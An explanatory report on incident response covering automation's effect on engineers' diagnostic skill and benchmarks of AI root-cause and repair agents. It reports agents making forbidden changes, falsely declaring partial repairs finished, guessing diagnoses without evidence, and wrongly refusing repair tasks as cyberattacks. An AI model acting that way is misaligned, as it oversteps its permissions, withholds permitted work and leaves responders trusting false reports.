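The research on software incidents can't show how much deep diagnosis matters overall. Apart from Maguire's 62 cases, the studies cover one incident at Etsy, three from the workshop, four in Grayson's work and four in *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations*. The companies at the workshop chose their own cases, and their teams had contained all three incidents before they became outages. Grayson deliberately chose difficult ones. Such collections contain few of the routine problems that a runbook solves and little evidence about inexperienced teams. The researchers mostly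 worked from records and memories after the event, so it is hard to keep knowledge of the outcome from influencing the account.

The studies also come from a small group of connected researchers. Grayson and Maguire both did their research at Ohio State, where Woods worked, and drew on the SNAFUcatchers companies. Allspaw now runs a consultancy in the field, and Maguire joined a company that makes incident software. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. Carim, Saurin and Dekker write in *How the cockpit manages anomalies* that only a few studies have applied Woods's account even in aviation, and they thought the account needed revising.

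The evidence shows that fixation, outdated mental models and slow briefings occur in real incidents, but not how many minutes each adds. For a familiar problem, a responder should try the known remedy first if it is quick and easy to reverse. Even if it fails, it may rule something out. A remedy that is slow or hard to reverse needs a better diagnosis first, as AWS's engineers decided during the Kinesis outage.

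## Does automation weaken people's ability to find faults?

Responders learn much of what they know by handling incidents, and automation now resolves more incidents before anyone sees them. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people responsible for the rare failures that machines can't handle, but tends to take away the practice they would need. Laboratory experiments support part of her argument, but results from realistic workplaces are mixed. None of the experiments discussed here tested engineers responding to software incidents.

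### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated the tasks they could specify and left operators the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these was to take over when the automation failed. When that happens, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work.

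Skills decline when people don't use them. Experienced operators could move a process to a new level smoothly in a few steps, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. A once-experienced operator who has since only watched the automation may overshoot too, and then have trouble telling whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy adjustment. An engineer who rarely repairs a service by hand could have the same trouble if the service got worse just after they restarted it.

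Diagnosis also depends on knowing how the plant behaves. People recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

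Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how it was running. They used this time to form predictions and decisions that they could draw on later. Someone who takes over from automation without warning has none of these. An engineer who needed 15 minutes to form them would use half of the 30 minutes in which GitLab aims to mitigate most severe incidents.

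A company could therefore have engineers who have forgotten how to diagnose a fault, or skilled engineers who don't know what the automation has been doing. Training helps with forgotten skills, but even a well-trained engineer responding to an alarm still has to find out what the automation has done recently.

Watching the automation doesn't keep people ready to find faults either. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

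The team with 90 routine 20-minute incidents and ten hard 10-hour ones a year also shows how much practice engineers can lose to automation. Suppose the team has ten engineers who split the incidents evenly, with one engineer on each. Everyone handles nine routine incidents and one hard one a year. If an AI agent took over 80 of the routine incidents, each engineer would handle only one routine incident and one hard one. The hard incidents would be no easier, and the engineers would have much less practice when they faced them.

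### Experiments in which automation fails

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how handing control of a task to automation affects people. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI program, which then failed. How much control they had kept before the failure strongly affected how well they understood the situation, and those who understood it less well took longer to make decisions afterward. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the poorer understanding was that people had begun to receive information passively instead of working things out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a different task and found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

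In 2014, Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and their colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that more automation improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and summarize it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation").

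The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is 1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse. The average was 0.51 in the 16 experiments that measured routine work, and −0.34 in the nine that measured performance after the automation failed. Five of those nine found a loss in performance. The correlations measure how consistently performance fell but not how far, so they can't be converted into extra minutes of diagnosis.

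The loss seemed much greater when the automation chose what to do than when it only analysed information, with an average correlation of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments that made this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is much less certain than it looks. If the difference is real, it would support letting an AI system investigate an incident while engineers choose the repair.

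The participants were also mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, either manually or with a computer system that provided one of three degrees of automation. Crews with more automation were no worse at dealing with failures, and they scored higher on a test of how well they understood the situation.

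Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve would not close, but the computer system kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. The test of understanding was about which measurements were important, but a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

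The objection about the valve matters most for operations, where either the equipment or the automation can fail. If a disk fails while an AI assistant is working normally, the nuclear experiment is the closer comparison, and it gives little reason to expect a slower diagnosis. The DynamoDB outage was more like the experiments in the meta-analysis, because the automation itself had broken.

The experiments mostly test whether people know what is going on when they take over, and on this they support Bainbridge, at least for simple tasks. None of them shows what happens to an engineer who supervises automation for five years, because a student who learned the task a few hours ago has no long-practised skill to lose.

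### The part automation plays in software incidents

Public incident reports contain some evidence that the difficult cases still reach people. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 reports in the VOID for terms such as "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". She narrowed the 459 results to 189 and labelled what automation had done in each incident, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it. People had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents.

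Automation often played several of these roles in the same incident, according to The VOID (2024). It sometimes made the incident worse by causing retry storms or interfering with access to logs. The problems people had to solve were typically more complex and harder to debug than those the automation was designed for.

The 75 percent figure is a poor measure of how often automation fails, because companies rarely publish reports about faults that their software repaired without help. Suppose automation clears 997 of 1,000 faults and people clear the other three. If the company publishes reports on those three and on one of the 997, people intervened in 75 percent of the published incidents but in only 0.3 percent of all faults. Nash's result fits Bainbridge's claim that automation leaves people the hard cases, but it does not show whether people had become worse at solving them.

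### Unaided skill after help from AI

Evidence from medicine covers months instead of hours. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can point out possible ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. If the patients in both periods were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in 17 after the software arrived.

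The patients in the periods compared may have differed. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, and the mix of patients could have changed with the season or for other reasons. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

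| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors had apparently learned nothing lasting from the software.

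The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. Still, Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial in advance and removed the AI completely, so their evidence deserves at least as much weight as the Polish study.

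The loss of skill could be larger or smaller in incident response than in colonoscopy. The doctors still performed the whole procedure several times a week or more, and the software only drew their attention to something on the screen. When an agent resolves an incident by itself, engineers get no practice from it. But spotting a small growth requires trained eyesight and constant attention, which may fade differently from an engineer's understanding of how services depend on one another.

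The closest evidence on people who are still learning comes from a randomized trial reported in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026). Professional software engineers learned to use a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77 percent of those without it.

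Judging from screen recordings, the engineers who handed the work over to the assistant learned less, while those who stayed involved in the problem learned about as much as usual. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who found the task difficult or dull may have handed over more.

Other trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* had mixed results. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, help improved performance at the time but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once the help was gone. The loss was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

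Good results with AI can also hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could use AI help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. While using AI, they had looked more skilled than they were. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

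Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, similarly argues that two programmers can submit equally good work with AI although only one has learned to do it alone. Yao searched the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, for signs of AI use, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries to fix a bug. The patterns suggest that contests that forbid AI let through people who use it alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement.

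These studies apply more to junior engineers than to senior ones. A newcomer who approves an agent's repair without working out why it is right is much like the engineers who handed over their coding task. But a quiz on a new library is very different from a live outage, where the evidence is incomplete and a wrong action can do damage. The randomized studies also lasted weeks at most, whereas engineers take years to learn a large system.

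### Should engineers keep practising by hand?

Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, uses Claude during incidents and worries about what this will do to engineers. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in August 2026, he imagines an incident in which Claude finds the error and suggests reversing a release, an engineer approves, and it works. He then asks what the engineer learned.

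In his view, senior responders are skilled because they have made mistakes in past incidents and watched colleagues debug, not because they are smarter than other engineers. Junior engineers used to get this experience from easy incidents, where they had to choose and type the repair commands under pressure. If AI handles the easy incidents, the first one they manage alone may be one that the AI could not solve, and they may misjudge how to respond.

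He fears that senior engineers will lose feedback. Companies put a small team on call for an important service, rather than 50 or 100 engineers who would each do it once a year, partly because people who are regularly woken by a fault want to fix its cause. If an agent deals with the fault every night, nobody is woken, so nobody insists on a permanent repair, and the engineers no longer see how the system responds to what they do.

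Palcuie calls on-call work a tax on people and hopes AI will take over the standard repairs, so that engineers can prevent whole classes of incidents. He does not want to keep night-time alarms for their educational value, but he says he has not resolved how engineers would learn without them.

*AI in SRE*, by Google reliability engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, takes a firmer view, calling it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the amount of work. They expect AI to increase the volume of new code fourfold or more, far beyond what people can review line by line. They want engineers instead to set the limits within which agents act, decide how to test them and maintain the "golden data", past incidents for which experts have confirmed the right response.

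There is a good case for using AI to help diagnose failures. Users gain nothing from a slower repair, and Google has measured shorter incidents when engineers had AI help. Many manual skills can also disappear without harm when the task itself disappears. An agent that gets stuck can hand over its entire investigation, as Google's does, which could give a responder some of the up-to-date knowledge of the system that the operators Bainbridge described lacked.

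But Papapanagiotou and colleagues also rely on human diagnosis. Their agent passes an incident to an engineer if it cannot find the cause or the situation falls outside its limits. They want engineers to concentrate on new and complex problems, which are the cases Bainbridge thought people would be least prepared for. The golden data comes from engineers who accept, correct or reject a suggested description of the repair. If those engineers can no longer tell a good diagnosis from a plausible one, the tests become less reliable too, and the company might not notice.

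Nash goes further than either, arguing in Google's Prodcast episode *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems* that more AI will require more experts, since somebody has to fix things when the AI doesn't work. She offers this as a "hot take" and gives no data. She also suggests an inexpensive way to spread expertise. One company collects chat messages in which its engineers mark something as newly learned and posts them in a channel that anyone can read.

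Palcuie and the Google engineers agree that AI should take the routine work and that people will still face unusual failures. They disagree on whether engineers can become good at handling unusual failures without handling many ordinary ones first. Setting limits for an agent and checking its past decisions might teach engineers a lot about how systems fail, but it might also resemble the classroom teaching that Bainbridge thought people would neither fully understand nor remember.

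Giving engineers practice on real incidents can prolong disruption for users. Suppose the agent in the earlier example resolves a routine incident in 5 minutes and an engineer takes 20. If the engineers took back 40 of the 80 incidents, each of them would handle four more a year, and users would suffer 10 more hours of disruption in total. To make up for that, the extra practice would have to shorten the ten hard incidents, which last 100 hours altogether, by a tenth, and nobody has shown whether it would.

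A company could test this with a randomized trial. One group of engineers would continue to handle a share of routine incidents, and the other would only supervise agents and maintain their tests. After a year, both groups would diagnose the same unfamiliar faults in a test system, sometimes without an agent and sometimes with one that had given a wrong diagnosis. The company would measure how long each engineer took to find the fault and how many harmful actions they took. It would need to analyse newcomers separately from engineers who had learned the work before the company introduced agents.

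If the supervisors, including the newcomers, did as well as the others, Google's position would be much stronger. If they were slower or more easily misled, the company would have to weigh that loss against the resources needed for practice. A trial with about 30 engineers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Anthropic trial. Detecting the smaller loss of 0.42 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 90 in each group. Google already has enough incidents to run randomized comparisons of its diagnostic tools.

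Ordinary incident statistics cannot show whether automation weakens engineers' ability to find faults. When the agent takes over 80 short incidents, the mean length of those that engineers still handle rises from 78 to 310 minutes, even if nobody's skill has changed. Fewer long outages overall would not prove that engineers had kept their skills either, because the agents might have improved.

### Simulated incidents

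Simulation would give engineers practice without making users wait. Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that wasn't possible, she recommended simulators, and she thought even a primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process.

The kind of simulator trainees need depends on the fault. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that people can recognize once the readings have settled. In cloud systems, for example, screenshots would be enough for a full disk. Faults that people recognize from changes over time require a simulator that responds as the real system would. A metastable overload would require one because trainees have to see how the load responds to each attempted repair.

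A trainee has to search for a simulated fault because only the trainer knows what it is. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses to particular faults. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a problem.

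In an exercise based on the DynamoDB outage, a trainer could delete a test service's address records, disable the automation that normally restores them and add an unrelated network fault. Engineers would practise writing the records by hand and questioning a reasonable first theory. The trainer would have to change the details, because engineers who had read AWS's account of the outage would know the answer.

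Engineers can also practise on real incidents after an agent has resolved them, by looking for the cause in the saved telemetry before reading the agent's answer. This is closer to asking for hints than to asking for solutions. It does not affect users, but the engineers cannot try a repair and see what happens, and Bainbridge thought such feedback was essential.

Simulations seem well worth using to rehearse rare manual repairs and to practice doubting a plausible diagnosis, although none of the studies above measured how much they help responders in later outages. Engineers can't use them to learn what a live system has been doing for the past hour, and simulations don't motivate people to fix a recurring fault the way losing sleep to it does.

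Exercises also take time that automation was supposed to save. Each year, the agent saves the ten-person team about 27 hours of routine work, but a two-hour exercise every three months would take the team 80 hours. Bainbridge also anticipated that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

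## How well do AI systems find the cause?

In tests on recorded failures, the best AI systems of late 2026 correctly identify the faulty component in almost 90 percent of cases, sometimes in less than a minute. They are less reliable at gathering evidence for their answers, and even less reliable at repairing a running system. Google and Meta report that automated help shortens incidents by an average of only 10 to 20 percent.

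### How a test works

Researchers usually test a diagnostic agent by deliberately breaking a demonstration system, for example by slowing down one service in a mock online shop. They record metrics, logs and traces from before and during the fault and give them to the agent, a language model that can use tools such as database queries. The agent then names a component as the cause, and the researchers can check its answer because they caused the fault. *OpenRCA* (2025), an early test for language models, has 335 cases from a telecom system, a bank and an online market.

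Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on the same cases in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, using eight public collections, including OpenRCA. They checked 542 cases and rejected 194, most often because the system already looked unhealthy before the fault or because the telemetry showed no sign of the fault. They chose 90 of the rest and deleted any records left by the fault-injection tools, which would have revealed the answer. The largest case has 5.6 million rows of telemetry.

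Each method received the telemetry, a list of components, and the times of the incident and of a healthy period before it. It had an hour to return a ranked list of likely causes. The main score is the share of cases in which the first cause listed was correct. Random guessing would score 5.5 percent.

### Finding the faulty component

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to feed it data and carry out its actions. Bi and colleagues tried three simple harnesses. The first gave the model prepared evidence and took its answer from a single call. The second let the model query the telemetry in SQL, a database language. The third was Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in which the model writes and runs its own analysis code.

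They compared these with five published agents that other researchers had designed specifically for diagnosis. The program controls part of the investigation in those agents, for instance by setting fixed stages or having several copies of the model vote. They also ran seven statistical methods that use no language model. The table gives results for three mid-priced models.

| Approach | Right first answer | Most accurate method |
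|---|---|---|
| Simple harnesses | 65–77% | Codex |
| Published diagnostic agents | 16–53% | FoA |
| Methods without a language model | 6–39% | NSigma |
| Random guessing | 5.5% | – |

Stronger models did better. Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 87 percent of the time on average over three runs, and 88.9 percent when the model reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, each case took about four and a half minutes and cost about 26 cents. The SQL harness with the same model was right about 85 percent of the time and took 45 seconds per case. The researchers could not afford to test Claude Fable or Claude Opus, so the best possible score may be higher.

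One case shows why the simple harnesses did so well. A wrong setting in an online shop cut the inventory service off from all requests, and its traffic dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none in less than a minute. The cart service, which calls inventory, had its connections refused and returned errors that reached the front end. A responder who looked for errors would have blamed the cart service, because inventory no longer received requests and so recorded no errors.

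The methods handled this case very differently, although all the agents used the same inexpensive model, GPT-6 Luna:

- Codex wrote a program that compared every measurement before and during the fault. The cart's error rate came top, but the output also included its log message about refused connections to inventory. Codex then read both services' logs and saw that inventory had answered until 01:59:22 and that the refusals began one second later. It named inventory after seven commands.
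- The SQL agent counted failing calls, searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections. It then checked inventory's traffic and named inventory too.
- FoA followed a built-in procedure for general incidents. The procedure never reads logs, and FoA blamed the cart.
- mABC, another published agent, followed the failing calls from the front end and examined only the calls that each service received. It stopped at the cart, since inventory was receiving no calls.
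- Two statistical methods, including NSigma, looked for measurements that had risen unusually. Inventory's traffic had fallen, so they ranked it second to last among 373 measurements.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the published agents. FoA normally chooses its procedure based on the fault type named in an alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld this because it would have revealed too much. They also had to rebuild three of the five agents from written descriptions. Fixed procedures may have been more useful to the weaker models they were written for.

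The cheaper models gave inconsistent answers. GPT-6 Luna with Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 percent in three runs on the same 90 cases, and it got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. A responder using such a model could ask several times and distrust an answer that changed. GPT-6.1 Sol was inconsistent on only 7 or 8 percent of cases but wrong on 13 to 16 percent on average, so most of its mistakes must have recurred in every run, and asking again would not have exposed them.

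Extra reasoning time added only two to four percentage points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. More kinds of telemetry did not obviously help either. The SQL agent solved almost all of the ten cases that contained only metrics, while the 17 cases with every kind of telemetry were the hardest for the simple harnesses. However, those 17 came from different collections and may have had harder faults.

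An agent's 45-second answer can't be compared directly with the 52 minutes that engineers at Kuaishou needed on average, because the agent started with the exact period of the incident and a case that contained one fault and some evidence of it. Bi and colleagues rejected cases with several faults or no visible evidence because they could not have scored them fairly. Responders have to deal with those incidents as well, as Roblox's engineers did when they faced two faults at once.

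### Right answers without enough evidence

An agent can name the right component by guessing from a typical symptom, so *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the agent has seen the facts that prove its answer. It contains 754 cases with 57 types of fault in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 microservices and a train-ticket service with 41. The researchers saved the output of the standard diagnostic commands for each case, so that agents could choose their own commands and still investigate the same incident.

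Both systems ran on Kubernetes, widely used software that places programs on machines and directs traffic to them. Kubernetes finds the running copies of a service by their labels. In one case, it was looking for copies of the shop's currency service that also had the label "production", but the copies lacked that label, so they received no traffic. Four facts can help to prove this:

- A: Kubernetes has found no copies of the service.
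- B: It is looking for copies with both labels.
- C: The running copies have only one of them.
- D: The configuration file shows both the labels it wants and the labels the copies have.

The investigation is complete if the agent has established:

A and (D, or both B and C)

The researchers call this evidence closure. An agent that reports a label mismatch after seeing only A and B is right, but it has not looked at the labels on the copies. Experienced engineers reviewed such a condition for every case, and each condition had three facts on average.

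GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly named both the component and the type of fault in 68 percent of cases in each system. It achieved evidence closure in only 39 percent of the shop cases and 40 percent of the train-ticket cases, so nearly half of its right answers lacked part of the evidence.

Wang and colleagues examined 100 investigations in which three models had reached the right answer but left the proof incomplete, to see whether the agents had proved it in a way the engineers had not thought of. Only five had reached it by another valid route. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without checking the setting or resource behind it, and in 22 it had guessed from evidence that fitted several faults. The agents also chose from a list of possible components and faults, which makes guessing easier than in a real incident.

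In one of the train-ticket cases, a login service could not connect to its database on port 34001. The agent correctly reported that the port number was wrong, but it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. A database that had stopped running would also refuse connections, and changing the port would not fix it. An engineer given this diagnosis would still have to look up the database's port.

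The choice of harness affected evidence gathering more than accuracy. With the model GLM-5.1, Codex achieved closure in 81 percent of the train-ticket cases, compared with 38 percent for a basic harness in which the model alternated between reasoning and using tools. Accuracy was 67 percent with Codex and 55 percent with the basic harness. In some cases, the agent had evidently collected all the necessary facts but misread them.

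In the hardest train-ticket cases, which resembled gray failures, the researchers overloaded a component or delayed its network traffic while services continued to look healthy. GPT-5 solved 88 percent of the easy cases and 89 percent of the medium ones, but none of the hardest. The best of the 11 models solved 29 percent of the hardest cases. None of the 11 was among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

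Wang and colleagues also gave three models examples of successful past investigations of similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 79 percent in the shop but fell from 58 to 56 percent in the train-ticket system. Past examples can mislead because the same symptom can have different causes. Engineers run the same risk when they start with the cause that comes to mind most easily.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the models' reasoning. They ran six freely available models on simulated failures, for a total of 48,000 runs, and used GPT-5 to label 3,073 of the transcripts. They list 16 kinds of error, including inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong, and blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of its source.

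Four errors were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence contradicted it. Transcripts containing one of these errors were at least 45 percent less likely to reach a right answer. These errors closely resemble fixation in people. But a difficult case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer, so correcting the reasoning might help less than this difference implies.

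These models were much weaker than current ones. With three guesses per case, the best model named the right component and fault only 36 percent of the time in one system and 9 percent in the other. Removing the traces often improved the answers. With the traces, the models had concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as which services shared a machine.

### From diagnosis to repair

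*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair a running system. Its 20 tasks used three applications: a chat service modelled on Slack, an online shop, and a program for managing a business. An agent had one hour and limited access. When it said the repair was finished, software monitored the service for three minutes under continuing traffic. Other tests restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had made only permitted changes and had not damaged protected data.

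The researchers ran 3,000 attempts with ten models at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra at a high setting did best, passing 64.3 percent of the time. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44 percent. The table shows what went wrong in the 1,948 failed attempts. An attempt can appear in more than one row.

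| Problem | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A fault, or damage from it, remained | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent stopped while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something it was not permitted to change | 448 | 23% |
| The agent never declared the repair finished | 317 | 16% |

Agents took their first correct action after a median of only 3.3 minutes. In 55 percent of the attempts with usable records, they carried out every step of the researchers' own solution, but 41 percent of those attempts still failed.

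About half of these failures happened because the agent stopped too soon. Its repair was right, but a queue was still draining, a restart had not finished, or the fault had left duplicate records that still needed cleaning up. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by spoiling a correct repair. In 38 attempts, for example, it set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far. Agents that left the system alone after a full repair passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that made further changes.

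Agents had particular trouble with several faults at once. On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. They declared the work complete in 549 of these, although only 15 passed. A responder who received one of the false reports would still have to discover that the outage was continuing.

More reasoning also improved repairs only slightly. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled. Occasionally a model refused a task because its safeguards misclassified it as a cyberattack. Retrying usually solved this, but someone responding to an outage might not expect to have to retry.

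Fu and colleagues designed the tasks to expose weaknesses in the strongest models, and 13 of the 20 use the same chat service, so the 64.3 percent is not an estimate for ordinary incidents. They did not grade the agents' explanations, so a correct first action does not prove a correct diagnosis. They cite a separate test, R2Act, in which both diagnoses and repairs were graded. In that test, 39.5 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair, depending on the model.

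*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares automated systems with human database administrators on 106 problems in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. A repair counts only if it meets safety conditions. The administrators repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent.

The systems diagnosed the problem in 32.7 percent of 848 automated runs, repaired it in 19.6 percent and repaired it safely in 12.4 percent. Diagnosis was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe. Chen and colleagues used earlier models, including GPT-5.5, and newer ones would probably do better. But *DiagDBench* (2026), a later test with 454 database faults labelled by experts, also reports persistent limitations in several agents.

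### Results in live use

Google's tools start investigating before an engineer does. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one that intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes searching for related anomalies, recent changes and similar past incidents. It cannot make any changes, and it links each finding to the original data. Another tool suggests a single likely cause and explains how to check it.

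Google ran an A/B test comparing incidents handled with and without AI help, and found that the time to mitigate was 10 percent shorter with it. Google reports a larger saving, about 44 percent, from its investigation dashboards, but only on the incidents they support. Those may be the more familiar ones, so the figure does not apply to incidents in general.

Google also tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. An agent must name the exact repair, including the program and version to roll back, and gets no credit for suggesting a rollback without those details. This standard is stricter than naming the right component and closer to what a responder needs.

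Meta has used automated investigations for longer. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which engineers write their investigation steps as programs, called analyzers, instead of instructions on a web page. The system does not rely on a language model to run them. An alert starts the right analyzer, which can call the analyzers of other services that might be at fault. DrP also ranks thousands of recent changes by how well their timing and wording match the alert, which shortens the list engineers get when they ask what changed.

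More than 300 teams at Meta use DrP, and it runs about 50,000 analyses a day. Meta reports that DrP has reduced the average time to resolve incidents by 20 percent, and by more than 80 percent for some teams. Fixed procedures did poorly in Bi and colleagues' test, but there FoA had to apply a general procedure to an unfamiliar system. Meta's engineers write procedures for services they know and test them against past incidents. Bi and colleagues suggest giving models such procedures as optional advice.

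Amazon, which sells the technology, offers weaker evidence. It reports a triage time of 13 minutes 35 seconds for an incident handled by the team behind Kiro, its AI programming tool, but one incident without a comparison cannot show how much time the technology saved.

Palcuie describes two incidents at Anthropic. In one, Claude recognized fraud behind what looked like ordinary server errors. In the other, it repeatedly misdiagnosed a broken cache as a shortage of capacity.

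The second mistake is easy to understand because a broken cache can look like a capacity problem. A cache stores results so that servers do not have to repeat work. When it breaks, the servers do all the work again and look overloaded. Adding servers may even help somewhat, although the fault remains. To find the fault, a responder has to ask why the same number of requests now takes more work. These two incidents are examples of what can happen and do not measure how often Claude is right.

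### Why high scores bring modest savings

A tool that finds causes much faster may shorten incidents only a little, because diagnosis is only part of an incident:

reduction in total time = share of time spent on diagnosis × reduction in diagnosis time

In Cloudflare's outage, the search took 71 percent of the time before the main repair, so a tool that halved the search would have saved about 35 percent. In Google's outage, the search took at most ten minutes out of three hours, and the same tool would have saved less than 3 percent. If diagnosis takes 30 percent of the time in a typical incident, Google's 10 percent saving could mean that engineers found the cause in a third less time, or that the tool helped with something else, such as choosing the repair.

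The simulations of incident times showed that a 10 percent improvement can easily go unnoticed in an average, so a convincing test needs many incidents. Meta's 20 percent figure is not directly comparable, because Meta measures the time until the system is healthy again and covers different kinds of incident.

Two tests of diagnosis may measure different things. Tran and colleagues gave models summaries of 950 real incidents and scored their answers by how closely the wording and meaning matched the published causes. On one measure of meaning, all eight models scored between 77 and 82 out of 100 for Microsoft Azure's incidents. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause. Their cases are more realistic than injected faults, but their scores are weaker evidence of whether a responder could act on the answer.

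Tests also leave out false alarms, although a live agent may receive many alerts that need no repair. Something is broken in every Incident-Arena task, so an agent never gets credit for recognizing that it should change nothing.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A wrong diagnosis can delay even an easy search, as AWS's automated triage did in October 2025 by pointing responders to the network instead of DynamoDB. The cost depends on how often the responder notices the mistake. Suppose engineers take 52 minutes to find a cause without help, as at Kuaishou. An agent gives an answer in one minute, and an engineer spends five minutes checking it. If the engineer recognizes every wrong answer and then starts an ordinary search:

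average time = 6 minutes + (share of wrong answers × 52 minutes)

An agent that is wrong 13 percent of the time reduces the average to about 13 minutes, and even one that is wrong half the time reduces it to 32 minutes.

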